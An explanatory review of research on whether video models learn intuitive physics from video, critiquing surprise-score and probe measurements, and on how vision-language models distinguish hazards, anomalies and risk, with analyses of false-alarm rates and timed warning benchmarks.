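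One way to give a model physical expectations is to build in objects and the rules they follow. ADEPT, which Smith, Mei and colleagues presented in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019), does this with two modules. The perception module separates the objects in each frame and represents each as an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball, except for screens that hide other things. The reasoning module keeps many guesses about where the objects are and runs each one forward in a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects move. When the next frame arrives, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit, a procedure called a particle filter. If a cube goes behind a screen and the screen then drops to show an empty floor, few guesses will fit, because objects in the engine normally continue to exist.

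Smith and colleagues report that ADEPT distinguished implausible scenes from plausible ones better than standard neural networks did, and often as well as people. Its design also makes faults easier to trace, since a researcher can check whether the perception module detected an object before looking for an error in the physics component.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents PLATO, a model with less built-in knowledge. It is designed to turn each object into a short code and follow that code from frame to frame, but it learns how objects behave from videos. Its developers gave it the exact outline of every object, so it did not have to find the objects itself. A camera in a real kitchen does not provide those outlines.

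Both designs reflect the core knowledge hypothesis in psychology, which holds that people are born with systems for reasoning about objects, space, numbers and other agents, or develop them very early.

V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos in the same way as its successor, V-JEPA 2, and has no built-in knowledge of objects or physics. If this training produces physical expectations, then a machine can acquire them through a general learning method alone.

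### V-JEPA against other models in 2025

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, from two simulated datasets, IntPhys and GRASP, and one dataset of filmed real objects, InfLevel. The model gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

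Untrained networks are a useful baseline because some videos contain accidental clues. On the GRASP videos about support, for example, untrained networks were right 58% of the time. A smaller version of V-JEPA reached 98% on the same videos, so most of its success came from training.

That version did well at permanence, continuity and support, but on solidity and collisions it was not significantly better than an untrained network. Both involve contact between objects, which is how a car or a falling pan injures someone. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such contacts may be too rare in the training videos, and that the model processes too few frames per second to follow them. Part of the InfLevel result has a simpler explanation, which is that its solidity and gravity tests depend on an introductory clip showing what the objects are like, and V-JEPA could not retain information from that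 far back.

The figures are best cases, since the researchers chose for each property the number of input frames that gave the highest score. The comparison with pixel prediction also relied on a single model. Bordes and colleagues later tested Cosmos-4B, which NVIDIA trained to generate video, and it scored 85% on IntPhys. They class it as a pixel predictor, so predicting learned features is not the only way to get a high score on that test.

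The vision-language models answered a question in words, which is a different task. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested newer models in a follow-up, *Pixels to Principles*, to find out where they fail. The best were right about 54% of the time on GRASP's physics videos, compared with about 80% for people. Poor basic vision is an unlikely cause of these errors, because Qwen 2.5 VL averaged 99.7% with its best method of answering on GRASP's simple questions about colour, shape and direction.

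Ballout and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the models. A probe shows whether information is present in a model, though not whether the model uses it. For the physics videos in GRASP, the vision part of the models held information about which videos were plausible, but the language part made poor use of it. On IntPhys 2, probes on both parts performed at chance. This could be because the models received one frame per second, so an object could vanish and return between frames.

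### IntPhys 2

Because V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, Bordes and colleagues made a harder version in June 2025. Its videos last about ten seconds and have realistic lighting, shadows and textures. In many, the camera moves so that an object leaves the view and comes back. Objects also stay hidden longer than in the older tests. The main set has 253 scenes of four videos each, which gives 506 pairs.

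| Model | Type | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | vision-language | not tested | 53.8 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | vision-language | not tested | 52.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | vision-language | 55.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | vision-language | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixel prediction | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Cosmos-4B | pixel prediction | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| V-JEPA | feature prediction | 98.3 | 53.8 |
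| V-JEPA 2 | feature prediction | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

V-JEPA fell from 98% to 54%. Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important reason, because a model that processes 16 frames at a time may no longer hold information about the object when it should reappear. If so, part of the drop comes from short memory rather than a lack of physical expectations. The difference hardly matters for driving, since a child can stay hidden behind a van for more than a few seconds.

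Even the best scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Random guessing on 506 pairs would usually score within about 4 points of 50%, so V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is probably above chance, but not by much. People judged videos one at a time, which is harder than comparing pairs as the prediction models did, but the human score had the advantage of being a majority vote of three.

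All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well a current vision-language model would do.

### Higher scores from trained probes

In June 2026, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 73.9% on IntPhys 2 for VideoMAE, a pixel predictor from 2022. The apparent rapid progress comes from a change in measurement. Instead of using the model's prediction error, the researchers trained a probe on 604 labelled IntPhys 2 videos and tested it on 204 others, from 51 scenes.

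Their metric is also stricter than the usual one. A scene counts as correct only if both possible videos get a higher plausibility score than both impossible ones. Random ordering succeeds 16.7% of the time, because only one of the six ways to pick the top two videos is right. In one run, the VideoMAE probe got 76.5% of scenes and 80.9% of individual videos right. The figure for individual videos is easier to compare with the 96.4% for people, though the test videos are only a fifth of the main set and the people had no labelled examples to learn from. Punzo and colleagues warn against comparing their results with published scores.

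The test has 51 scenes, so each scene counts for about two percentage points. Results also varied considerably between runs. V-JEPA 2 averaged 66.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

When the researchers trained the probes on randomly reassigned labels, the scores fell to about chance, so the probes had not succeeded merely by being flexible. When the researchers shuffled the frames of the test videos, most scores fell sharply, by 23.5 points for VideoMAE, but the score for V-JEPA 2.1 did not change. Its probe must have been using clues that do not depend on the order of events, which makes it a doubtful measure of physical expectations.

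*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used a simpler set-up and reported lower scores. It tested probes on several video generators and encoders, and for every model the probes judged roughly 55% to 68% of individual IntPhys 2 videos correctly. The generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which is further evidence against a special advantage for feature prediction.

Probes may do better than surprise scores partly because they can use features from earlier layers. Using the original IntPhys videos, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that the difference between possible and impossible events becomes readable about a third of the way through the encoder, is clearest in the middle third and fades towards the output. A surprise score compares features at the output, so it may miss information present a few layers earlier.

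### When the score follows the motion

A surprise score is appealing largely because, unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples of impossible events. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether the score responds to physics or to something that usually goes with it. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or fell below it.

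| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Gap | impossible | possible |

The researchers varied the scene in 256 ways and rendered each variant in its original colours and with two kinds of colour change, making 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the features of the other 36. Within a setting, clips that end in a stop and clips that end in a fall begin with the same 12 frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both. Any difference in error must come from the last 36 frames.

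The average error was higher when the sphere stopped, both over the gap and on the solid platform. Over the gap, this is consistent with physical understanding, because a sphere cannot stop in mid-air. On the platform, physical understanding would produce the opposite order, because the sphere should come to rest rather than pass through. The order of the scores depended on whether the sphere stopped, regardless of whether that was physically possible.

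If the test had used only gaps, V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to predict that objects need support, and if it had used only platforms, the model would have appeared to predict that objects pass through each other. The four-video design of IntPhys 2 protects against both mistakes. Scores near 50% on that test may arise in the same way, with a model getting one pair in a scene right for the same reason it gets the other wrong.

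Hristov and colleagues also tried to use the score to flag impossible clips. They chose a threshold on 24 separate variants and applied it unchanged to the clips in their original colours. Balanced accuracy was 53.9% overall, 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% on the platform. The threshold flagged about 69% of the lawful clips and, as the balanced accuracy implies, about 77% of the impossible ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that a clip was impossible.

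On the solid platform, the threshold wrongly flagged every sphere that came to rest, and flagged only about 54% of those that passed through. A kitchen monitor with the same errors would raise an alarm whenever someone dropped something onto a worktop.

Other experiments in the study show what else can affect the score. In simulated videos of objects interacting, replacing a clip with copies of one of its frames raised V-JEPA 2's average error, even though nothing moves in such a clip. This comparison is imperfect because a ball frozen in mid-air is itself physically odd. Changing the colours or brightness throughout a clip lowered the error, and this is a better control because it leaves the physics unchanged.

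*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) reported that its small prediction model reliably detected implausible events. The model's surprise score rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when an object abruptly changed colour. Hristov and colleagues tested the same model on a simulated block-pushing task. In 233 of 256 episodes, its error was higher when they coloured the block blue, like the object that pushes it, than when they coloured it orange. The two findings are compatible, because a score can react strongly to a jump and still shift with colour. But a threshold for detecting implausible events that was chosen for orange blocks may then fail for blue ones.

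The platform experiment shows that a higher error for impossible events in one setting is poor evidence that the error measures physical implausibility in general. The experiment covers one kind of simulated scene and one model, and it does not show that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical information. On IntPhys 2, a simple probe trained by the same researchers classified 57.9% of clips correctly, modestly above the 50% for a probe that had only basic statistics about the pixels.

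### Where in the picture the error arises

A whole-video score can also be correct when the error has nothing to do with the violation. If a ball vanishes on the left and the error rises only around a curtain on the right, the average error may still be higher for the impossible video. Xu and Cai therefore marked the time and place of each violation, using the area where the object differs between the two matched videos. They then calculated S twice, once over the whole picture and once only inside the marked area.

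They compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the dataset made for PLATO. The model was an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA they were training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children.

| | Right inside the marked area | Wrong inside the marked area |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

The scores disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the model got credit for error that arose away from the violation. In the other 24, the model responded correctly at the violation, but the average obscured this.

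This checkpoint was weak. It was right on 44% of pairs by the whole-video score and 47% by the localised one, both below chance, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs both before training and at the end of it, so agreement alone is not evidence of understanding.

The choice of score also changed which finished model ranked higher on continuity. A V-JEPA trained on other head-camera recordings of children had an accuracy of about 80% over the whole video but 54% inside the marked area. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet video had about 68% over the whole video and 73% inside the marked area. The score inside the marked area is more relevant for a safety system, because an alarm should point to the thing that is wrong.

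### Whether video alone can teach physics

Garrido and colleagues take V-JEPA's success as evidence that core knowledge does not need to be built in. Their smaller experiments partly support this. A version trained on only 128 hours of how-to videos was still right on more than 70% of IntPhys pairs for every property tested. But the kind of video mattered, as a version trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, did little better than guessing.

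*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposing case. The team trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, because what children see might teach physics better than internet video does. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same tests, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52%, and a model trained on 128 hours of how-to videos scored 54%. Neither more video nor a child's viewpoint seemed to help. Su and colleagues suggest that the models fall short because they only watch, whereas a child can also act, for example by pushing a cup and seeing it fall.

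The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that 472 hours is a small fraction of what a child sees. All their scores are also based on prediction error, and the platform experiment suggests that a model with a poor surprise score may still have physical knowledge. Punzo and colleagues' probes found much more information about plausibility in V-JEPA 2 than its surprise score suggests.

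Adding actions does not solve the measurement problem either. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict the result of an action. All three made larger errors when given the wrong action, so they had learned something about what actions do, but changes of colour also raised their errors.

On present evidence, models can learn from video alone to expect that objects persist and move smoothly in simple scenes. Nobody has shown that they learn reliable expectations this way about objects that stay hidden for long or collide. Building physics into a model has not resolved this either, since PLATO had to be told where the objects were. Surprise scores and probes can also give very different results for the same model, so researchers may have to agree on a measurement before they can say what models learn from video.

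### Impossible events and dangerous ones

Even a perfect detector of impossible events would miss most dangers, because nearly everything that injures people is physically possible. The impossible events in IntPhys 2, by contrast, never happen outside a simulator. If a toddler pulls the handle of a pot that sticks out over the edge of a stove and the pot tips over, the detector would not flag it, because everything that happened obeys the laws of physics. The better a model predicts falling objects, the lower its surprise score will be as the pot falls.

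A system that detects improbable scenes as well as impossible ones can still miss dangerous ones. In *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022) define plausibility as the probability of encountering a scene in the real world. They rendered more than 36,000 images of rooms, some with impossible changes, such as a desk floating in the air, and others with unlikely ones, such as a dinner plate on the floor. A score for how unusual a scene is would rank the plate, which is mostly harmless, above a pot handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, which is common but dangerous.

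Surprise scores also have a timing problem. They compare a prediction with what the video then shows, so they can rise only after the event has begun, but a warning about the pot has to come while the pot is still on the stove.

Physical expectations are still useful for such a warning if a system uses them to look ahead. It must predict that pulling the handle would tip the pot and that the water would land on the child. Some tests come closer to this than IntPhys. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, the Physion test requires a model to predict whether objects will make contact, which is how many injuries begin. But the correct answer is "yes" both for a ball that will touch a cushion and for a pan that will hit a child, even though only the pan calls for a warning.

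## Hazard, anomaly and risk: three different judgements

A warning system has to judge whether something can cause harm (hazard). This judgement is easy to confuse with whether the scene is unusual (anomaly) or whether the harm is likely and serious enough to act on (risk). Vision-language models give many false alarms on tests that require these distinctions.

### What the words mean

OSHA's *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002), a guide from the US workplace safety agency, defines a hazard as "the potential for harm". In practice this often means a condition or activity that can cause injury or illness if nobody controls it. The guide's main example is a rotating pulley in a metal shop, which is a hazard even on days when it injures nobody, because it could pull in the hand of a worker clearing a snag.

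Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

The guide doesn't use this formula, but it tells employers to start with the jobs whose hazards are most likely to occur and have the most severe consequences. In the pulley example, the likelihood is high because the machine is running and has no guard. A guard would reduce the risk, although the pulley behind it could still sever a finger. A pot of boiling water with its handle over the edge of the stove is a hazard in any kitchen, but the risk is much greater when a toddler is in the room.

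An anomaly is something that breaks the normal expectations for a scene. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, stress that an anomaly need not be dangerous. A scene can therefore be hazardous, anomalous, both or neither:

| | Ordinary | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | a family eating at a table | a teddy bear in a refrigerator |
| Hazardous | a pot handle sticking out over the edge of a stove | a plugged-in toaster on the rim of a full bath |

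Risk does not appear in the grid because it is a matter of degree.

### Borderline cases

Indukuri and colleagues describe a first responder who mistakes someone's red costume for blood and so overlooks a real hazard nearby. The costume may be an anomaly at an emergency scene, but it can't hurt anyone. Even real blood doesn't fit the definition of a hazard well, since it is mainly evidence that something has already caused harm. A responder would still want to know about it, so a system that reported only hazards would leave out useful information.

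A kitchen knife in use is a hazard by OSHA's broad definition because it can cut the cook. Indukuri and colleagues prompted their models with a narrower definition, under which a scene is hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate physical harm to people or put property in significant danger. Normal activities in an appropriate place count as safe, so a cook chopping onions is safe. The same knife at the edge of a worktop within a toddler's reach is hazardous, even though this is a common sight in kitchens.

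Ladders are common on building sites, but one that stands in front of a closed door is a hazard because anyone who opens the door may knock it over. Whether it is also an anomaly depends on what "normal expectations" means. A badly placed ladder may be quite normal if the phrase refers to what people usually see. If it refers to what people ought to do, the ladder is anomalous, but so is almost every hazard that breaks a safety rule, which leaves few scenes that are both hazardous and ordinary.

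When Indukuri and colleagues labelled images for their test, they agreed less often about anomalies than about hazards. They left out the images they could not agree on, so the test probably has fewer borderline cases than real life.

### The overreaction problem

In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to "fires" that turned out to be fireplace videos on television screens. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested whether VLMs make similar mistakes. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 100 pairs of similar images, each with one emergency and one safe scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a mannequin. They then asked 17 models whether each scene appeared dangerous or safe.

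The models caught between 70% and 100% of the emergencies, but they also called between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the 96% rate and caught every emergency because it called nearly every scene dangerous. Larger models also raised many false alarms. On the 100 safe images, the supplement to the later conference version, *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026), lists 54 each for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The text of the 2025 paper gives rates of 38% to 42% for these three models, but its precision and recall figures imply the higher numbers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

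In 88% to 98% of each model's false alarms, the model correctly identified what was in the picture but exaggerated the danger. For example, LLaVA-Next-7B flagged a picture of a man harvesting carrots as dangerous because the soil might collapse and bury him. It also flagged a card trick because the magician might bite down on a sharp card.

These answers are silly as warnings, but each describes a potential for harm, just as OSHA's guide lists a strained back among the hazards of ordinary grinding work. The labels in the test, however, reflect whether anybody needs to intervene, which is closer to a judgement of risk. Some of the overreaction may therefore come from confusing hazard with risk, and the question "dangerous or safe" does little to prevent that confusion.

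All 17 models misjudged seven safe images, mostly because they misidentified what was in them. They mistook a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen for a real storm, and ketchup for blood.

The pattern also appeared in real photographs. On 25 pairs collected from the web, four of the models had a recall of 88% to 100% and a precision of 57% to 68%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the generated images were not the main cause.

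Choi and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Telling the models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk that required action raised precision and lowered recall. Adjusting the probability at which an answer counted as "dangerous" had a similar effect on InternVL3-8B. By default, this model gave 31 false alarms and missed 20 emergencies. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the published figures imply about 18 false alarms and 37 misses. The researchers write that false alarms still dominate after this adjustment, but by these figures misses outnumber false alarms, and the total number of errors is about the same as before.

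### A test with four kinds of scene

Indukuri and colleagues argue that a forced choice between safe and dangerous contributes to the problem, because a model that detects something odd has no separate way to report it. In July 2026 they published a test with 610 images: 213 safe, 113 anomalous, 111 hazardous, and 173 both anomalous and hazardous. They generated the images from descriptions of pictures in public datasets, and the subjects included construction sites, natural disasters and weapons. Their analysis used equal numbers from each of the four classes, so half of the images were hazardous and half were anomalous.

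The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large, Ministral 14B and Ministral 3B. Every prompt defined "hazard" and "anomaly" and required a separate label for each. One version gave only instructions, another included four worked examples, one from each class, and a step-by-step version had the model look for sources of harm, then for anomalies, and then choose the labels. The table gives the range across the six models.

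| Prompt | Hazard precision | Hazard recall | Anomaly precision | Anomaly recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.60–0.77 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.39–0.86 |
| Step by step | 0.60–0.73 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Worked examples | 0.75–0.82 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.69–0.88 |

With the step-by-step prompt, the models caught nearly every hazard but gave many false alarms. This may be because the prompt begins by asking for anything that could cause immediate harm, and a model that searches for such things will usually find some. Worked examples made the models more selective but also made them miss more hazards.

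The researchers also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best F1 for hazards was 0.85, which three models reached when given worked examples. The researchers take this as a sign that VLMs are approaching the level of reasoning the task requires. However, a program that called every image hazardous would have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The best F1 for anomalies was 0.74, only slightly above the 0.67 for calling every image anomalous.

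Gemini 3 Flash with worked examples did best when both hazard and anomaly labels counted, getting 23% of them wrong. Its precision and recall imply that about 16% of its hazard labels and 31% of its anomaly labels were wrong, so at least three in ten images had at least one wrong label.

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models often mistake anomalies for hazards. Their published scores are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the scores combine false alarms on anomalous scenes with false alarms on ordinary ones. For example, a model that gave 71 false alarms on 100 harmless anomalies and 100 ordinary safe scenes (invented figures) could have given 60 of them on the anomalies, which would make the anomalies the likely cause, or about 35 on each group, which would not.

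The researchers also tried to find out whether vision was the weak point by replacing each image with a one-paragraph description written by Gemini 3 Flash. Most models did no better, and several did worse. This is weak evidence that the models' reasoning was at fault, because a neutral description may leave out the detail that makes a scene dangerous.

When the researchers ran their prompts on the images from Choi and colleagues, the instructions-only version was significantly more accurate than the original question (p = 0.0022). They suggest that four categories help a model reason. Their narrow definition of a hazard could also explain the result, since the earlier study had also reduced false alarms by requiring a clear and immediate risk. Testing a prompt with the same definition but no anomaly category would help separate the two explanations. The version with worked examples did poorly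 on these images, although it had given the best hazard scores on the new ones.

The study also had only about 100 images per class, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Its labels came from a few annotators who were not safety experts.

### How many alarms would be real

With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.73. Half of the test images are safe, so for every 100 hazardous images there are 100 safe ones. The model would catch 96 of the hazardous images and raise 96 / 0.73 ≈ 131.5 alarms in total, of which about 35.5 would be false. Its false-alarm rate, the share of safe scenes it judges dangerous, is therefore about 36%.

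Hazards are much rarer in most places than in this test. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hazardous and the model keeps the same error rates on 100,000 scenes.

| | Hazardous scenes | Safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 96 | about 35,500 |
| No alarm | 4 | about 64,400 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only about one alarm in 370 is real. Worked examples help less than their higher precision suggests. With them, the same model had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82, which makes about one alarm in 220 real but triples the number of misses. For half of the alarms to be real at a recall of 0.96, the model could give false alarms on only about one in 1,000 safe scenes.

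The error rates would probably differ in practice. Half of the safe images in the test are anomalous, whereas most real scenes are ordinary and may cause fewer false alarms. But even if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

The frequency of one in 1,000 is also an assumption, and the true frequency depends on the place and the hazard. Chen and Zou (2025), in *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, labelled 10,013 photographs of construction sites for violations of four safety rules. Seventy, or 0.7%, showed a worker inside an excavator's operating zone. At that frequency, about 2% of Gemini 3 Flash's alarms would be real. The photographs are not a random sample of a working day, so the frequency on an actual site could be quite different.

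### Workers and excavators

A model may raise a false alarm about an excavator because it fails to recognise the worker or the machine, fails to register how far apart they are, or registers the distance but gives it too little weight. Zhou (November 2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*.

Zhou took photographs from the Chen and Zou collection, removed all the workers with editing software and pasted one worker back in, either near the excavator or far from it. This produced 355 pairs in which only the worker's position differed. Zhou asked two open-weight models from 2025 whether the worker was inside or close to the machine's operating zone, and they had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Zhou also recorded a score for how much more probable "HAZARD" was than "SAFE" as the model's answer, with positive scores meaning that "HAZARD"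 was more probable.

| | No worker | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "HAZARD" answers | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean score | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "HAZARD" answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, mean score | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |

(The study's headline figure for Qwen and distant workers is 74%, calculated from the probabilities of the complete answers.)

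Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by only another 0.62. The worker's presence had 2.4 times as much effect as the worker's position, and for InternVL the ratio was 3.2. Qwen answered "HAZARD" about two times in three even when the worker stood 3.5 to 20.6 machine-sizes away.

Zhou attributes this to co-occurrence, meaning that the models have learned to associate danger with workers and excavators appearing together. The results fit that explanation, although the study did not examine the training data. InternVL's answers had another cause, since an excavator and a question about hazards were enough to produce an alarm even when no worker was in the picture.

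Distance had some effect on the models' hazard scores. Qwen gave the near image the higher score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. Zhou also trained probes on the models' internal activations, which distinguished near from far with a balanced accuracy of 75% for Qwen and 83% for InternVL, compared with 55% and 50% for the models' own answers. For the edited images, much of the necessary information was therefore present in the models but had too little influence on their answers.

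It is less clear that this explains errors on real photographs. Zhou tested Qwen on 70 unedited photographs of violations and 70 of safe scenes, all showing both a worker and an excavator. Qwen correctly labelled 65 of the 70 violations (93%) but only 8 of the 70 safe scenes (11%). The distance probe did no better than chance on these photographs, so Qwen may have failed to register the distance.

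At those rates, an alarm gives a site manager almost no information. The full collection has 654 safe photographs with both a worker and an excavator, so roughly 9.7% of the photographs with both show a violation. If Qwen's error rates held for all of them, about 10.1% of its alarms would be real, only slightly more than if it flagged every one of those photographs.

Zhou then tried to correct the bias. Switching off individual model components did not selectively remove false alarms. A more successful method adjusted Qwen's internal activations only when the probe indicated a distant worker. At the same recall, Qwen recognised 58% of safe scenes with this method, compared with 36% when the threshold was changed instead. The method changed none of InternVL's answers. It would probably not work on real photographs yet, because it relies on the distance probe.

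*Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms in video by listing descriptions of harmless look-alikes alongside the descriptions of each hazard. For fire, the look-alikes include steam, stage smoke and normal cooking smoke. This could help with errors like the fireplace and ketchup ones, if the developers anticipated the look-alike.

Both of Zhou's models are small, but false alarms are also common in larger and newer models. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of the safety warnings that models give during a video, found no model that combined high recall with few false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 gave many warnings on videos with no risk.

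### Whether false alarms are the cheaper error

Indukuri and colleagues accept that mistaking ketchup for blood makes a system less useful, but they consider false alarms preferable to misses. For a single decision this is often right. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the cost of missing a hazard and F the cost of a false alarm. Giving the alarm is better than staying silent when

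p × M > (1 − p) × F

In the example where one alarm in 370 is real, the alarms are worthwhile if catching the hazard outweighs the burden of 369 false alarms. If a parent glances at the stove for ten seconds after each false alarm, the glances take about an hour in total, which is worth spending to prevent a serious scald. Choi and colleagues cite a cost of $1,000 to $2,500 per incident for sending out a fire crew, so if each false alarm did that, the total would be roughly $370,000 to $920,000 for every real fire. They therefore argue that medical triage can favour recall, while home monitoring needs higher precision to keep people's trust.

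The calculation assumes that people respond to the 370th alarm as they did to the first. If they respond to only some alarms, the share of hazards that the whole arrangement deals with is

recall × share of alarms that people respond to

If users respond to one in ten alarms from a system with a recall of 0.96, they deal with fewer than 10% of hazards. If they respond to nine in ten from a system with a recall of 0.80, they deal with 72% (the response rates are invented). So beyond some point, additional false alarms lead to more missed hazards. Zhou and Choi and colleagues both warn of this "alarm fatigue", but neither study measured how people respond, so their results don't show where that point is. In a car that brakes by itself, a false alarm can also cause harm directly.

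Developers can instead decide first how many false alarms people will tolerate and then catch as many hazards as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. Even with the false-alarm rate limited to 1% for each short stretch of audio, the system gave 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That estimate is very rough because it comes from about six minutes of recordings, but low rates add up quickly when a system makes judgements continuously. A kitchen monitor that checked one image a minute would make 1,440 judgements a day, so it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.07% to average no more than one false alarm a day.

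## Noticing a hazard before anyone is hurt

Most of the tests described so far show a model a picture or clip and ask a question about it. In a kitchen or a car, the person who needs a warning has usually not noticed the danger and so won't ask, and the warning helps only if it comes before the harm. Several tests now require the model to point out a danger without being asked, to do so before the harm occurs, or both.

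### Three ways to score one scene

Suppose a camera is recording a pot of boiling water on a stove, with the pot's handle sticking out over the edge. A toddler starts walking towards the stove at 4.0 seconds. From 7.0 seconds the child is almost certain to pull the pot down, and the water lands at 7.5 seconds (the times are invented).

The least demanding test asks a model whether the scene is dangerous. A harder test leaves out the question, so that the model has to raise the danger itself. A timed test also takes account of when the warning comes. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, base their timing score on four moments that annotators mark in each video:

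- **Intent onset:** the action first heads towards danger (4.0 seconds in the kitchen scene).
- **Intervention deadline:** 200 milliseconds before the point of no return (6.8 seconds).
- **Point of no return:** harm becomes highly probable (7.0 seconds).
- **Impact:** the harm happens (7.5 seconds).

A warning between the onset and the deadline earns 100 points. Later warnings earn less, and the published results imply 50 points up to the point of no return and 25 from then until the impact. Warnings before the onset or after the impact earn nothing.

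The table applies the three kinds of test to five systems, all of which answer correctly when asked.

| What the system does unasked | Asked | Unasked | Timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | correct | missed | 0 |
| Warns at 2.0 seconds | correct | caught | 0 |
| Warns at 5.0 seconds | correct | caught | 100 |
| Warns at 6.9 seconds | correct | caught | 50 |
| Warns at 7.2 seconds | correct | caught | 25 |

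The warning at 2.0 seconds scores zero, which seems wrong because that is when a parent could most easily turn the handle inwards. Pu and colleagues designed their score for household robots' actions, where an alarm before the robot has done anything risky is a false alarm. But a pot handle over the edge is a hazard before anyone moves, so in scenes like this the rule penalises the most useful warning.

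The newest commercial models with scores in this section, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Answering when asked

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on indoor hazards such as loose cables, wet floors and blocked exits. The test has 500 yes/no questions about whether a scene contains any hazard, 500 multiple-choice questions, and 707 open-ended questions in which the model must describe the main hazards and what they could lead to. GPT-4o marked the open-ended answers, giving 70% of the weight to accuracy and the rest to conciseness and coherence.

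| Model | Yes/no (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 | 91.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.6 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 78.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 85.3 | 91.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4 | 63.0 | 61.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at describing hazards but scored below chance on the yes/no questions. It may have raised too many false alarms. The open-ended questions are about generated videos and panoramas that all contain hazards, whereas the yes/no questions include ordinary rooms, so a model that finds danger everywhere would do well on the open-ended questions and badly on the yes/no ones. Answers in the wrong format could also have lowered the yes/no score, and the published results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

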